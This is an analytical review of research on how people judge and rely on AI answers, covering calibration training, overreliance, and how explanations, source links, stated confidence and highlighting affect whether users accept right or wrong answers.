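People often say that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves the most, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. They argued that people need the same skills to do well and to recognise good work. If that is right, people who are bad at checking AI answers will also be bad at judging how well they check them.

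Some researchers think the effect may be a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone guesses they scored 14 out of 20. People who scored 7 overestimate by seven points and people who scored 17 underestimate by three, although nobody has more insight than anyone else. Luck adds to the pattern. Some people are in the lowest group only because they had a bad day, and their guesses are too high because they reflect how they usually do. Fernandes and colleagues cite this criticism, but also point to large studies that found the effect again.

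Koch argues that AI weakens the link between competence and confidence instead of making the effect stronger. A novice's essay usually reads like one, but with AI she can hand in something that looks expert, and she may judge herself by how it looks. Koch expects people's output to improve much more than their understanding, and their opinion of themselves to follow the output. Their calibration would then get worse or fail to improve, and people with very different skills would feel similarly confident. He doesn't expect this to happen to everyone, because expertise, outside feedback or careful reflection can protect against it.

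The law-test studies partly support the flattening. In the second study, the lowest scorers overestimated themselves more than the highest scorers did, by 1.42 standard deviations without AI but only 0.73 with it. Using a statistical model designed to deal with the artefact, Fernandes and colleagues found the effect among people working alone but not clearly among AI users.

However, AI also made people's scores more alike. In the first study, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16. Someone who scored 16 may only have been luckier than someone who scored 14, and neither could be expected to know that. The flatter link may therefore mean that AI reduced differences in performance without changing how well people judged themselves. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they did.

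In the second study, both groups overestimated their performance by about the same amount, which does not fit Koch's claim that the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI. The first study did suggest a wider gap, but only compared with the earlier sample of people working without AI.

People also don't always judge their own ability by the finished work. Participants in the law test kept the same opinion of their unaided ability, and the essay writers generally lost confidence in theirs.

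Researchers need to measure what people can do without AI to test whether their understanding lags behind their output. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 students. Students who practiced with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better during practice than students without it, but 17 percent worse when they later worked without AI. This is good evidence that output and understanding can diverge, though it doesn't show what the students believed about themselves.

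*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which is too recent to be in Koch's review, tested how well people predict their own scores. Its 704 participants, in five groups, predicted their scores on a final test with six scored items. All five groups underestimated themselves, by an average of 0.93 items in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had used AI with no further support. The differences among the five groups were not statistically significant, but the results for these two are compatible with AI having raised predictions, relative to scores, by anything from almost nothing to about 0.8 items. The groups also did not differ detectably in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

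How overconfidence affects reliance also depends on what people overestimate. Koch cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their own competence relied on an AI too little. People who overestimate the quality of what they produced with an AI are more likely to rely on it too much and leave its errors in place.

### Whether feedback or experience helps

Experience didn't correct the overestimate in the law-test studies. After 20 problems, participants thought slightly more highly of their joint work with GPT-4o than before, but nobody had told them which answers were wrong. The promised bonus for accuracy didn't noticeably help either, though it was only 50 pence. In Ren's study, students who had used AI more often before the experiment were more likely to accept wrong advice, with odds about 20 percent higher for each standard deviation of use.

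Feedback has had mixed results. Koch reports that Li and colleagues found people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was gone. Telling participants during the task how they were doing reduced this effect but did not remove it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who received feedback intended to improve their awareness of their own thinking underestimated their final scores by 0.60 items, about the same as people who had used AI without that feedback. The students in Ren's study learned after each task whether they had been right, but the published results are averages over all 24 tasks, so they don't show whether students got better at judging ChatGPT's advice over time.

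The kind of feedback users get probably matters. A user who learns that 13 of her 20 answers were right knows how good the finished work was. To learn how well she can judge an answer, she also needs to know which of the seven wrong ones she was sure about, and whether she had checked them.

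## Training people to judge themselves and to check

Training for people who use AI can make their self-confidence more accurate, improve their ability to check answers, or get them to check more often. Many trials combine these aims and report a single result, such as the number of correct final answers, so they can't show which of the three the training changed.

Suppose a user checks 40 percent of an AI's wrong answers and spots the error in half of those, but believes she would spot it in 90 percent. The table shows how three hypothetical training courses might affect her.

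| | Wrong answers she checks | Errors she spots when checking | Errors she believes she would spot | Wrong answers caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 90% | 20% |
| After learning to check better | 40% | 75% | 90% | 30% |
| After forming a habit of checking | 60% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| After learning how well she checks | 40% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

The better checking technique and the stronger checking habit catch the same number of errors, but the habit takes 50% more checks. Judging her own ability accurately helps her catch more errors only if she acts on that judgment, for example by phoning a pharmacist when she knows she might misread the leaflet.

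Wei and Shang recommend that researchers test whether each kind of training changes what it is meant to change. After a lesson in lateral reading, for instance, they would measure whether students use the method and, separately, whether they reach the right conclusion with it. They also recommend testing whether training that makes people accept fewer wrong answers leads them to reject right ones too.

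### Methods for making self-confidence more accurate

In their second study, Ma and colleagues compared three methods of calibrating people's confidence in their own answers. The 241 participants made the same kind of income predictions as in the first study, but without any help from AI. After ten practice predictions, they made 20 more under one of four conditions:

- **Thinking of the opposite (57 people).** Before rating their confidence, participants named features of the profile that favoured the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
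- **Betting (67 people).** Participants started with 200 coins and could stake up to ten on each answer. They won the amount they had staked if they were right and lost it if they were wrong.
- **Feedback (55 people).** Before the 20 predictions, participants made another 20 for practice. After each one they saw the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high, too low or about right. At the end they saw how their average confidence compared with their accuracy.
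- **No calibration (62 people).** Participants only made predictions and rated their confidence.

Feedback and thinking of the opposite both lowered expected calibration error compared with no calibration, but betting made no detectable difference. Participants found thinking of the opposite more complex and mentally demanding than the other conditions. Feedback did not make the task more unpleasant, but it took extra time, and a trainer can give it only on questions whose answers are known.

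Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed because the coins, worth half a cent each, were too small an incentive. The betting rule was also flawed because it gave people no reason to work out how sure they were. A person with a chance p of being right wins an average of 2p − 1 coins for every coin she stakes. This is positive whenever p is above 0.5, so to win the most coins on average she should stake all ten whether she is 55 or 95 percent sure.

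Other rules do reward accurate confidence. Under the quadratic rule, a person who states a confidence of c loses (1 − c)² points if she is right and c² points if she is wrong. Someone with a 70 percent chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average if she says "70 percent", 0.25 if she says "50 percent" and 0.30 if she says "100 percent". But a better rule may not be enough to correct overconfidence. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, describe an experiment by Martin and colleagues in which neither feedback based on another rule that rewards accurate confidence nor telling people the right answers reduced their overconfidence.

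All three of Ma and colleagues' methods also improved accuracy, which makes the calibration results harder to interpret. If a person is 80 percent confident and gets 70 percent of her answers right, the gap is ten points. If her accuracy rises to 76 percent and her confidence stays the same, the gap shrinks to four points, even though she is no better at judging herself. The feedback group had seen the answers to 20 extra cases, which could have taught them which jobs tend to pay well. Accuracy probably doesn't explain everything, though, because the betting group was also more accurate than the group without calibration but not detectably better calibrated.

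Participants misjudged their own calibration, so a trainer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have picked the wrong method. Those who had received no calibration training rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than did those who had thought of the opposite or received feedback, but their self-confidence was the least accurate.

Cau and Spano tested whether the benefit of feedback lasts into the next set of questions. In their second study, 159 participants made 20 income predictions with immediate feedback, then received a full report on their calibration and a label such as "over-confident". Of these, 53 then made 20 more predictions without AI. Their accuracy was 62.3 percent during the feedback and 60.4 percent afterwards. The number whose average confidence exceeded their accuracy by more than five points rose from 42 to 44. Cau and Spano conclude that telling people about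 their calibration is not enough to improve it.

This result qualifies Ma and colleagues' findings but doesn't overturn them. Cau and Spano had no group without feedback, and participants were already receiving feedback during the baseline predictions, so the baseline would include some of the benefit if the feedback worked quickly. Participants in Ma and colleagues' third study also got 78 percent of their first answers right after similar feedback, compared with 60 percent in Cau and Spano's study, even though both teams took their cases from the same income data. Ma and colleagues may have chosen cases that were easier to learn from.

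In Cau and Spano's first study, 116 of 128 people were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident. The five-point limit is strict for a test of 20 questions. Someone who knows they are right 60 percent of the time in the long run would still fall outside it about half the time through luck. But luck would make people look underconfident about as often as overconfident, so it can't explain a ratio of 116 to one.

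### Why calibrated people still accepted wrong answers

In their third study, Ma and colleagues included the AI again. It was still right 75 percent of the time, but now it always showed its confidence. Of the 117 participants, 57 went through the feedback session first and 60 did only a few demonstration tasks. Everyone then made a first prediction, saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer.

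The feedback group was better calibrated, showed less underreliance and gave more accurate final answers, but its overreliance was not significantly different. The group's first answers were already better than the AI's, and seeing the AI's advice did not improve them significantly, so most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come before the advice.

The fall in underreliance may therefore come more from knowledge of incomes than from better use of the AI. A person who knows more about incomes scores better on this measure even if she treats advice the same way as before. When Ma and colleagues counted only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, the feedback group's final answers were not significantly more accurate than the other group's.

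Ma and colleagues offer several explanations for why overreliance did not fall. The feedback may have improved calibration too little. It also made participants more likely to choose the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's. The feedback group made fewer errors than the other group when the AI's confidence was a good guide, but more errors when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right.

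This habit probably explains only part of the result. If the cases had the same mix as in the first study, the AI was wrong in five of the 20 and highly confident in only one of those five. Following the more confident side should have helped participants reject the other four. The study was also less able to detect a change in overreliance than in underreliance. With five wrong AI answers and 15 right ones per person, one answer changes a participant's overreliance by 20 percentage points but her underreliance by less than seven.

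The asymmetry matters because the two kinds of error can do different amounts of harm. Suppose a person sees 15 right answers and five wrong ones. Training lowers her underreliance from 20 to about 13 percent and leaves her overreliance at 60 percent, so she makes five errors instead of six. If rejecting a right answer does 20 units of harm and accepting a wrong one does 100, the total harm falls from 360 to 340, or by about an eighteenth, while the number of errors falls by a sixth.

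Accurate task self-confidence also does little to help people who don't know the answer. The woman with the painkiller already knows she can't work out a drug interaction, so her task self-confidence needs no correction. To reject a wrong reply, she has to be able to judge the reply itself, which this kind of calibration training doesn't teach.

In Cau and Spano's study, people became more accurate and better calibrated by copying the AI. After the feedback phase, another 53 participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and then gave a final answer and confidence rating. Their accuracy rose from 62.9 percent in the feedback phase to 70.3 percent. Their expected calibration error fell from 0.163 before they saw the advice to 0.088 afterwards. (The paper also gives 0.15 for the same final answers, so the size of the fall is uncertain.)

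The 49 participants who had been overconfident in the feedback phase accepted 86 percent of the AI's wrong predictions (overreliance) and rejected 11 percent of its right ones (underreliance). They therefore accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones, which they accepted 89 percent of the time. Cau and Spano similarly conclude that the improvement came from excessive agreement with the AI and not from critical assessment of its advice.

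### Correcting people who overrate or underrate themselves

Training that lowers overconfident people's estimates of their own ability might harm people who already underestimate themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice labelled as coming from an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers made the advice right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right.

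Between the two sets, half the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained why any wrong choices were mistaken. The other half answered the same four questions without learning the results.

After the tutorial, people estimated their own scores more accurately. Among those whose first estimate was wrong, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions. Reliance on the AI changed in opposite directions for the 50 people who had overestimated their first score and the 37 who had underestimated it.

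| | Overestimators, before and after | Underestimators, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Relative AI reliance | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Relative self-reliance | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

The overestimators' gains did not meet He and colleagues' strict threshold for significance, but the underestimators' losses did. He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators learned they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI. The tutorial may have encouraged this, because the AI gave wrong advice on two of the four tutorial questions, compared with two of six elsewhere. Participants' ratings of their trust in the AI did not change, although the underestimators became less willing to switch to its right answers.

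Chance could produce much of this pattern even if the tutorial had no effect. On a six-question test, people who score low through bad luck tend to be classed as overestimators and do better next time, while people who score high through good luck tend to be classed as underestimators and do worse. The underestimators' lead over the overestimators shrank from 27 points to four, as one would expect if luck had produced the initial gap.

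The improvement in self-assessment has the same problem. Suppose every participant has a 57 percent chance of getting each question right, which was the average accuracy in the experiment, and always estimates her score at four. If a researcher leaves out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, the others misjudge their scores by an average of 1.45 questions in the first set and 1.03 in the second. Although nobody in this example has learned anything, the fall is nearly as large as the one He and colleagues observed.

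He and colleagues also report that changes in self-assessment accounted for 59 percent of the overestimators' improvement in accuracy. But they calculated self-assessment by subtracting a person's actual score from her estimate. If a participant makes the same estimate twice but scores higher the second time, this measure falls as her accuracy rises, so the two would be strongly related even if participants' estimates did not change.

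We can avoid these problems by comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, because luck affects both groups equally. This comparison showed no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the second set of questions. He and colleagues think that the benefit to overestimators and the harm to underestimators cancelled out. That is possible, but we would also see this result if the tutorial had little effect on anyone. To help decide between these explanations, we could compare overestimators who took the tutorial with those who did not.

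### Making people think before they accept

Another approach tries to make people think harder about each answer without teaching them anything. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions. As He and colleagues describe them, one design showed the AI's advice only on request, another asked people to make their own decision before seeing it, and a third made them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the advice did.

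The designs date from before ChatGPT, and later evidence for asking people to decide before seeing the AI's advice is mixed. Cau and Spano cite several experiments where this improved accuracy or reliance, but in some studies people agreed with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. That also happened in their own experiment, where participants answered first and then accepted most of the wrong advice.

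Cau and Spano's third group received AI help tailored to how they had done in the feedback phase. Most of these participants saw the AI's prediction immediately when the AI was highly confident, and only after giving their own first answer when it was not. Overreliance was 76 percent among the 46 overconfident people in this group, compared with 86 percent among those who always answered first, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that answering first protected people from wrong advice.

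With a chatbot, a more direct way to make people think is to ask them questions about its explanation. Ren did this with half of the students who used ChatGPT, and that half reportedly accepted fewer wrong recommendations. Ren's figures contradict each other, though, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Extra thought also may not help people who don't know the subject. A reader who knows nothing about pharmacology, for example, can spend a long time on a reply about a painkiller without finding the mistake in it.

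Cau and Spano used questionnaires to measure two traits that might help people use AI advice better: need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort, and readiness to consider opposing evidence. People with a high need for cognition were no more accurate in the main task than the others, but they estimated their accuracy at 72 percent on average, compared with 66 percent for the others.

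Actively open-minded thinkers, who are willing to weigh evidence against their own views, were more accurate (68 percent compared with 63 percent for the others). But when they had AI help, they did not seem better at spotting its mistakes. Among the overconfident participants who received advice, the more open-minded half accepted 89 percent of right predictions and 86 percent of wrong ones. The less open-minded half accepted 80 and 74 percent, although the difference for wrong predictions narrowly missed significance. The open-minded participants seem to have gained by following an AI that was usually more accurate than they were. Cau and Spano did not try to change either disposition, so the results don't show whether training people to be more open-minded would help.

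### Teaching people to check

People can get better at telling right answers from wrong ones by learning more about the subject or about where the AI fails. A paper by He and colleagues cites an example of each. Lai and colleagues wrote tutorials that taught people the patterns a model had learned, which they could then use on the task themselves. Chiang and colleagues used a short session to explain that a model may do worse on data unlike what it learned from. Afterwards, people relied less on the model's wrong answers in such cases. Unlike a general warning, this kind of lesson gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others.

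AI literacy lessons are broader, and researchers often evaluate them with self-ratings. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people did an exercise called LLMimic, in which they played a language model being trained, and 133 people did a different activity. The LLMimic group rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points compared with 51.4, or a little over half a standard deviation. The difference was clearest on questions about understanding, applying and programming AI and about working with data. None of these questions directly asks whether a person can tell that a particular answer is wrong.

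Trust fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 after LLMimic and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the other activity. The paper suggests that trust fell because both activities discussed the limitations of AI. Role-playing a language model seems to have raised people's opinion of their own knowledge but lowered their trust only slightly more than the other activity did. The trust ratings don't show whether people became more doubtful of wrong answers in particular or of right ones too.

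*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compares the behaviour of 76 middle-school students who attended a short AI literacy workshop with that of 40 who did not. It reports that the workshop improved how students managed their exchanges with a language model during a science task. The study treated this behaviour as the main outcome and analysed the quality of the students' final answers separately.

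The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the school timetable, so the two groups may have differed in teacher or ability from the start. Students in the same class also tend to resemble each other, which reduces the information in the sample. If each class had 20 students and a tenth of the variation in behaviour came from differences between classes, 116 students would provide about as much information as 116 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 40 students assigned individually. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson did not reduce students' overreliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT. A brief lesson may change how students talk to a chatbot more easily than it changes which answers they believe.

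Lateral reading is a more specific skill that teachers taught before ChatGPT. Wei and Shang cite 2021 work by Breakstone and colleagues, in which college students learned to evaluate internet sources critically in an online course. The method starts from a web page, whose author or publisher a student can look up. A chatbot's answer may not include a source, so the student first has to pick out a claim that can be checked and find an independent source to check it against. Success at judging websites is encouraging, but it doesn't show that students can do this extra step.

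Practice at correcting mistakes might also help. Wei and Shang describe an experiment by Olney and Cade (2025) in which people corrected a virtual student and took tests before and after. The results suggest that how much people learn depends on the effort they put into the correction. If this applies to chatbots, a trainee who has to explain what is wrong with an answer and rebuild it should learn more than one who replaces it with the right one. This remains to be tested, because the participants were not using a chatbot in an ordinary way.

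Little is known about how long any of these effects last. Ma and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Cau and Spano each tested people within a single session, typically lasting 20 to 32 minutes. Wei and Shang found that few of the studies they examined included delayed tests of what students remembered or could apply to new problems. They recommend testing whether people can find new errors on their own after the support is removed. A trainer could do this by sending trainees a mix of right and wrong answers a month later, without reminding them of the course.

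### When confidence grows faster than ability

A course can make people better at checking and still leave them worse off if it raises their confidence more than their skill. In the simple model of the decision to check, one answer in ten is wrong, accepting a wrong answer means a loss of 100, and each check means a loss of 4. Suppose a user would catch 20 percent of errors but believes she would catch 30 percent. She doesn't check, so her expected loss is 10. A course then raises her real chance of catching an error to 30 percent and her belief to 90 percent. She now checks every answer, and her expected loss rises to 4 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 11, because she still catches too few errors to make up for the effort of checking.

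The harm is greater if the course makes the user confident enough to give up a better check. Say phoning a pharmacist takes time and trouble equal to a loss of 6 and catches 95 percent of errors, for a total expected loss of 6.5. After the course, she believes reading the leaflet herself would give an expected loss of only 5, so she stops phoning. Her real expected loss rises from 6.5 to 11.

Some evidence suggests that confidence about AI can grow without better judgment. In Cau and Spano's second study, participants predicted their own accuracy before the task began. Each extra point of self-rated AI literacy on a five-point scale was associated with a prediction 11 points higher, but self-rated literacy had no detectable relationship with actual accuracy. In a 2025 study of college students by Rheu and Cho, cited by Wei and Shang, students who understood how language models work reported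 more fact-checking. However, some forms of self-efficacy, and knowledge of the tools' features, were associated with less checking and a stronger tendency to assume that machines are reliable.

These are correlations, so they don't prove that a course that raised self-efficacy would reduce checking. They do suggest that what people become confident about matters. A student who has learned to write good prompts may feel competent with AI in general and see less need to check its answers, even though she hasn't practiced finding errors.

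Trainers can reduce the risk of overconfidence by having trainees test themselves on answers known to be right or wrong. If a trainee expects to catch nine out of ten errors but misses five, seeing the ones she missed gives her a reason to lower her estimate of her ability and some examples to learn from. The set should include plenty of right answers, because otherwise she could score well by rejecting everything.

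## Changing what the AI shows with its answer

Developers can try to improve reliance without training users by changing what appears beside an AI's answer. A chatbot might add its reasons, links to sources, a confidence label or a warning. These additions can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or they can just make people accept more or fewer answers, whether right or wrong.

### Explanations and links

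Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of adding explanations and source links to an AI's answers. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose text the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know that. Each answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

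The table gives the share of final answers that matched Theta's.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When Theta showed only its answer, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

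Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Acceptance rose more for right answers, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two increases, so explanations may not have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In written comments, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. They seem to have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of reliability.

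Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 percent and raised acceptance of right answers by six points. The evidence for the rise is weaker, because a change that small could be chance in a sample of this size. Links made less difference when the answer already came with an explanation.

The best version depends on how often the AI is right. At Theta's 50 percent accuracy, people who saw only links got 52.6 percent of the questions right, compared with 47.7 percent for those who saw only an explanation. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, they would get 69.2 percent right with links and 72.1 percent with explanations. The two versions would do equally well at an accuracy of about 75 percent. Above that, explanations would do better overall, though people would still miss more of the AI's errors than they would with links.

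### What people did with the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that offered them. Opening a link made the most difference when Theta was wrong.

| When Theta was wrong | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|
| No links offered | 19.5% |
| Links offered but not opened | 24.2% |
| At least one link opened | 37.0% |

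People who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63 percent of the time. The links were real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues found that the pages were mostly accurate. Some pages may not have contained the deciding fact, because the researchers had asked an AI search engine why the wrong answer was right and picked three of its sources at random. Participants may also have read the fact but missed what it meant for Theta's answer. The published figures can't separate these explanations. They also don't show that opening a link caused the improvement, because the people who opened one may have been more careful to begin with.

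Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including the wrong ones. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although fewer than a third of the final answers were right even with links. Confidence with links was nearly the same when Theta was right (5.50).

Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) while thinking aloud. The participants looked at sources in 64 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent in the experiment, perhaps because someone was watching. When ChatGPT was wrong and they checked a source, they ended with the right answer seven times and kept ChatGPT's wrong answer four times.

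The 16 participants also went through their questions again and followed up with ChatGPT, for example by asking it to explain step by step or say why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only eight. Some said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

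Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contained evidence that the answer was wrong. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share just under half.

Participants accepted 83.3 percent of wrong answers with consistent explanations, 73.2 percent of those with no explanation, and 69.7 percent of those with explanations that contradicted themselves. A contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect without making people much more suspicious than they were when there was no explanation. Readers could spot the contradiction about Brazil with one division and no outside source, and Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice contradictions in texts this short.

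The contradictions occurred in GPT-4o's explanations for three questions and weren't randomly assigned, so people may have found those questions easier to get right for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so we don't know whether a contradiction would also lead people to reject a right answer.

### Checking an answer against a document

A user who gets a link still has to find the relevant part of the page. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to spare people that search. Their 162 American participants judged 15 answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. One group had the whole article. Another had the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, according to a standard search method. A third group read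 an explanation by gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The same model had also written the answers. Its original answers were all right, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones too. On average, 30 percent of the answers participants saw were wrong.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
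| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The estimates follow from the other percentages if exactly 30 percent of each group's answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made different mistakes. In a set of 100 answers with ten errors, people who read explanations would accept about six errors and reject two right answers. People with the whole article would accept about three errors and reject eight right answers. People with passages would accept two errors and reject 14 right answers.

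In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Calculated from the estimates, it is about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. By this measure the groups differed little, and the explanations mainly lowered the threshold for accepting an answer. The calculation is rough, though. With explanations, d′ would be 1.5 if people had accepted 96 percent of right answers instead of 98.

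Participants had some reason to believe the explanations, because the instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The researchers had actually told the model to justify the answer it was given, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. An AI that looked for faults might have persuaded people less often.

People shown passages had the opposite tendency, accepting significantly fewer answers than the 70 percent that were right. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the passages weren't enough to settle it. If the woman with the painkiller saw three paragraphs from the leaflet and none mentioned blood pressure, she might reject a correct reply or miss a warning in a paragraph the search had left out.

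The groups differed mainly on complex answers, such as a list of threats to an animal or a summary of findings. All groups judged these less accurately than simple answers, such as a place name. People with the whole article judged complex answers significantly more accurately than people with explanations did, but accuracy on simple answers was similar across the three kinds of support. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

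Irons and colleagues left out articles for which participants had not opened the material, or had opened it for too few answers, so their experiment shows what happens when people use these aids. Designers cannot count on people using them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened the links for only about a quarter of the answers that had them.

### Stated confidence

Some designers want the AI to say how sure it is, so that people know which answers to check. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the AI began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though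 they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The wording of an AI's answer can almost determine whether people use it or look the answer up themselves. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people used an AI's answer 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92 percent of the time after "I'm completely sure it's". Even phrases with nearly the same meaning had quite different effects. People relied on the answer 52 percent of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 percent of the time after "I'm pretty confident it's". Part of the difference between those two phrases may be chance, because all the published shares are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase.

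In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. In their experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with five options each. They answered alone, saw advice from a scripted AI that was right on ten puzzles, and could then change their answer. The advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues called a label calibrated if right advice had high confidence or wrong advice had low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. Calibrated labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over people's first answers, and miscalibrated ones by only two.

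The next table gives odds ratios comparing harmful choices with helpful ones. The harmful choice is to keep a wrong first answer when the advice is right, or to give up a right first answer when the advice is wrong. A ratio above 1 means people made the harmful choice more often.

| Label | Rejecting right advice | Following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Miscalibrated | 6.29 | 0.46 |
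| High confidence | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Low confidence | 5.96 | 0.14 |

The same numbers appear twice in the table because wrong advice with a calibrated label is, by definition, wrong advice with a low-confidence label. The table therefore has one main finding, which is that people tended to follow advice labeled high-confidence and ignore advice labeled low-confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label didn't fit the advice. A simpler explanation is that they believed the labels, even though the labels were little more accurate than chance. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was right about the advice on eight and wrong on seven.

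The 20-point gain also overstates what ordinary calibration can do. In the calibrated cases, every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence answer was wrong, but a real AI can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones so perfectly. Each kind of label also appeared with different puzzles, in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gain.

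Stated doubt might help more if it prompts people to open a source. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (2025), Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz answers from a custom version of ChatGPT, with or without "I'm not sure...". Each answer came with a source that either supported it or was unrelated. Participants opened the source 70 percent of the time when ChatGPT expressed doubt and 30 percent when it didn't. After opening the source, they adopted 58 percent of answers if it was supporting and 16 percent if it was unrelated.

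Sohn and colleagues had six participants, so their results are only a hint. When ChatGPT expressed doubt, adoption fell by seven percentage points for answers with supporting sources and by ten for answers with unrelated ones. The gap between those two drops amounts to about two answers out of 60. The published figures also imply that people who didn't open the source adopted nearly all the answers with unrelated sources but only about 62 percent of those with supporting ones, although they should hardly have been able to tell the two kinds apart. Half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, but the study reports adoption only by type of source, so we can't tell whether people accepted fewer wrong answers when ChatGPT expressed doubt.

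### Highlighting important text

Highlighting could direct people to the parts of an answer that they most need to check. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, tested bold type in two randomised experiments, with 338 American university students and 563 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw hospital discharge instructions next to a version by GPT-4o. This version was either accurate or wrong about important medical details, which the researchers had altered in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. Half the participants saw key parts of GPT-4o's text in bold, including all six altered places in the second experiment. Everyone then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

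Bold type had no detectable effect on average trust in either experiment. The first experiment's estimate is very imprecise, but the second rules out a difference larger than about a tenth of a point.

Bold type could help people by making them trust accurate texts more and altered texts less, but their average trust might then stay the same. Ahmed and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether bold type helped people distinguish accurate texts from altered ones. They did test whether it helped people who habitually depend on AI, and found no sign that it did.

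They call this learned dependency, which they define as habitual reliance on AI that grows with repeated use, often at the expense of independent thinking. Participants rated their own dependency before seeing the texts. Those with higher ratings trusted GPT-4o's text more overall, and their trust varied less with its accuracy. In the second experiment, the results imply that each extra point of dependency went with about 0.8 points more trust in an altered text, even with the original beside it, but only 0.4 points more in an accurate one.

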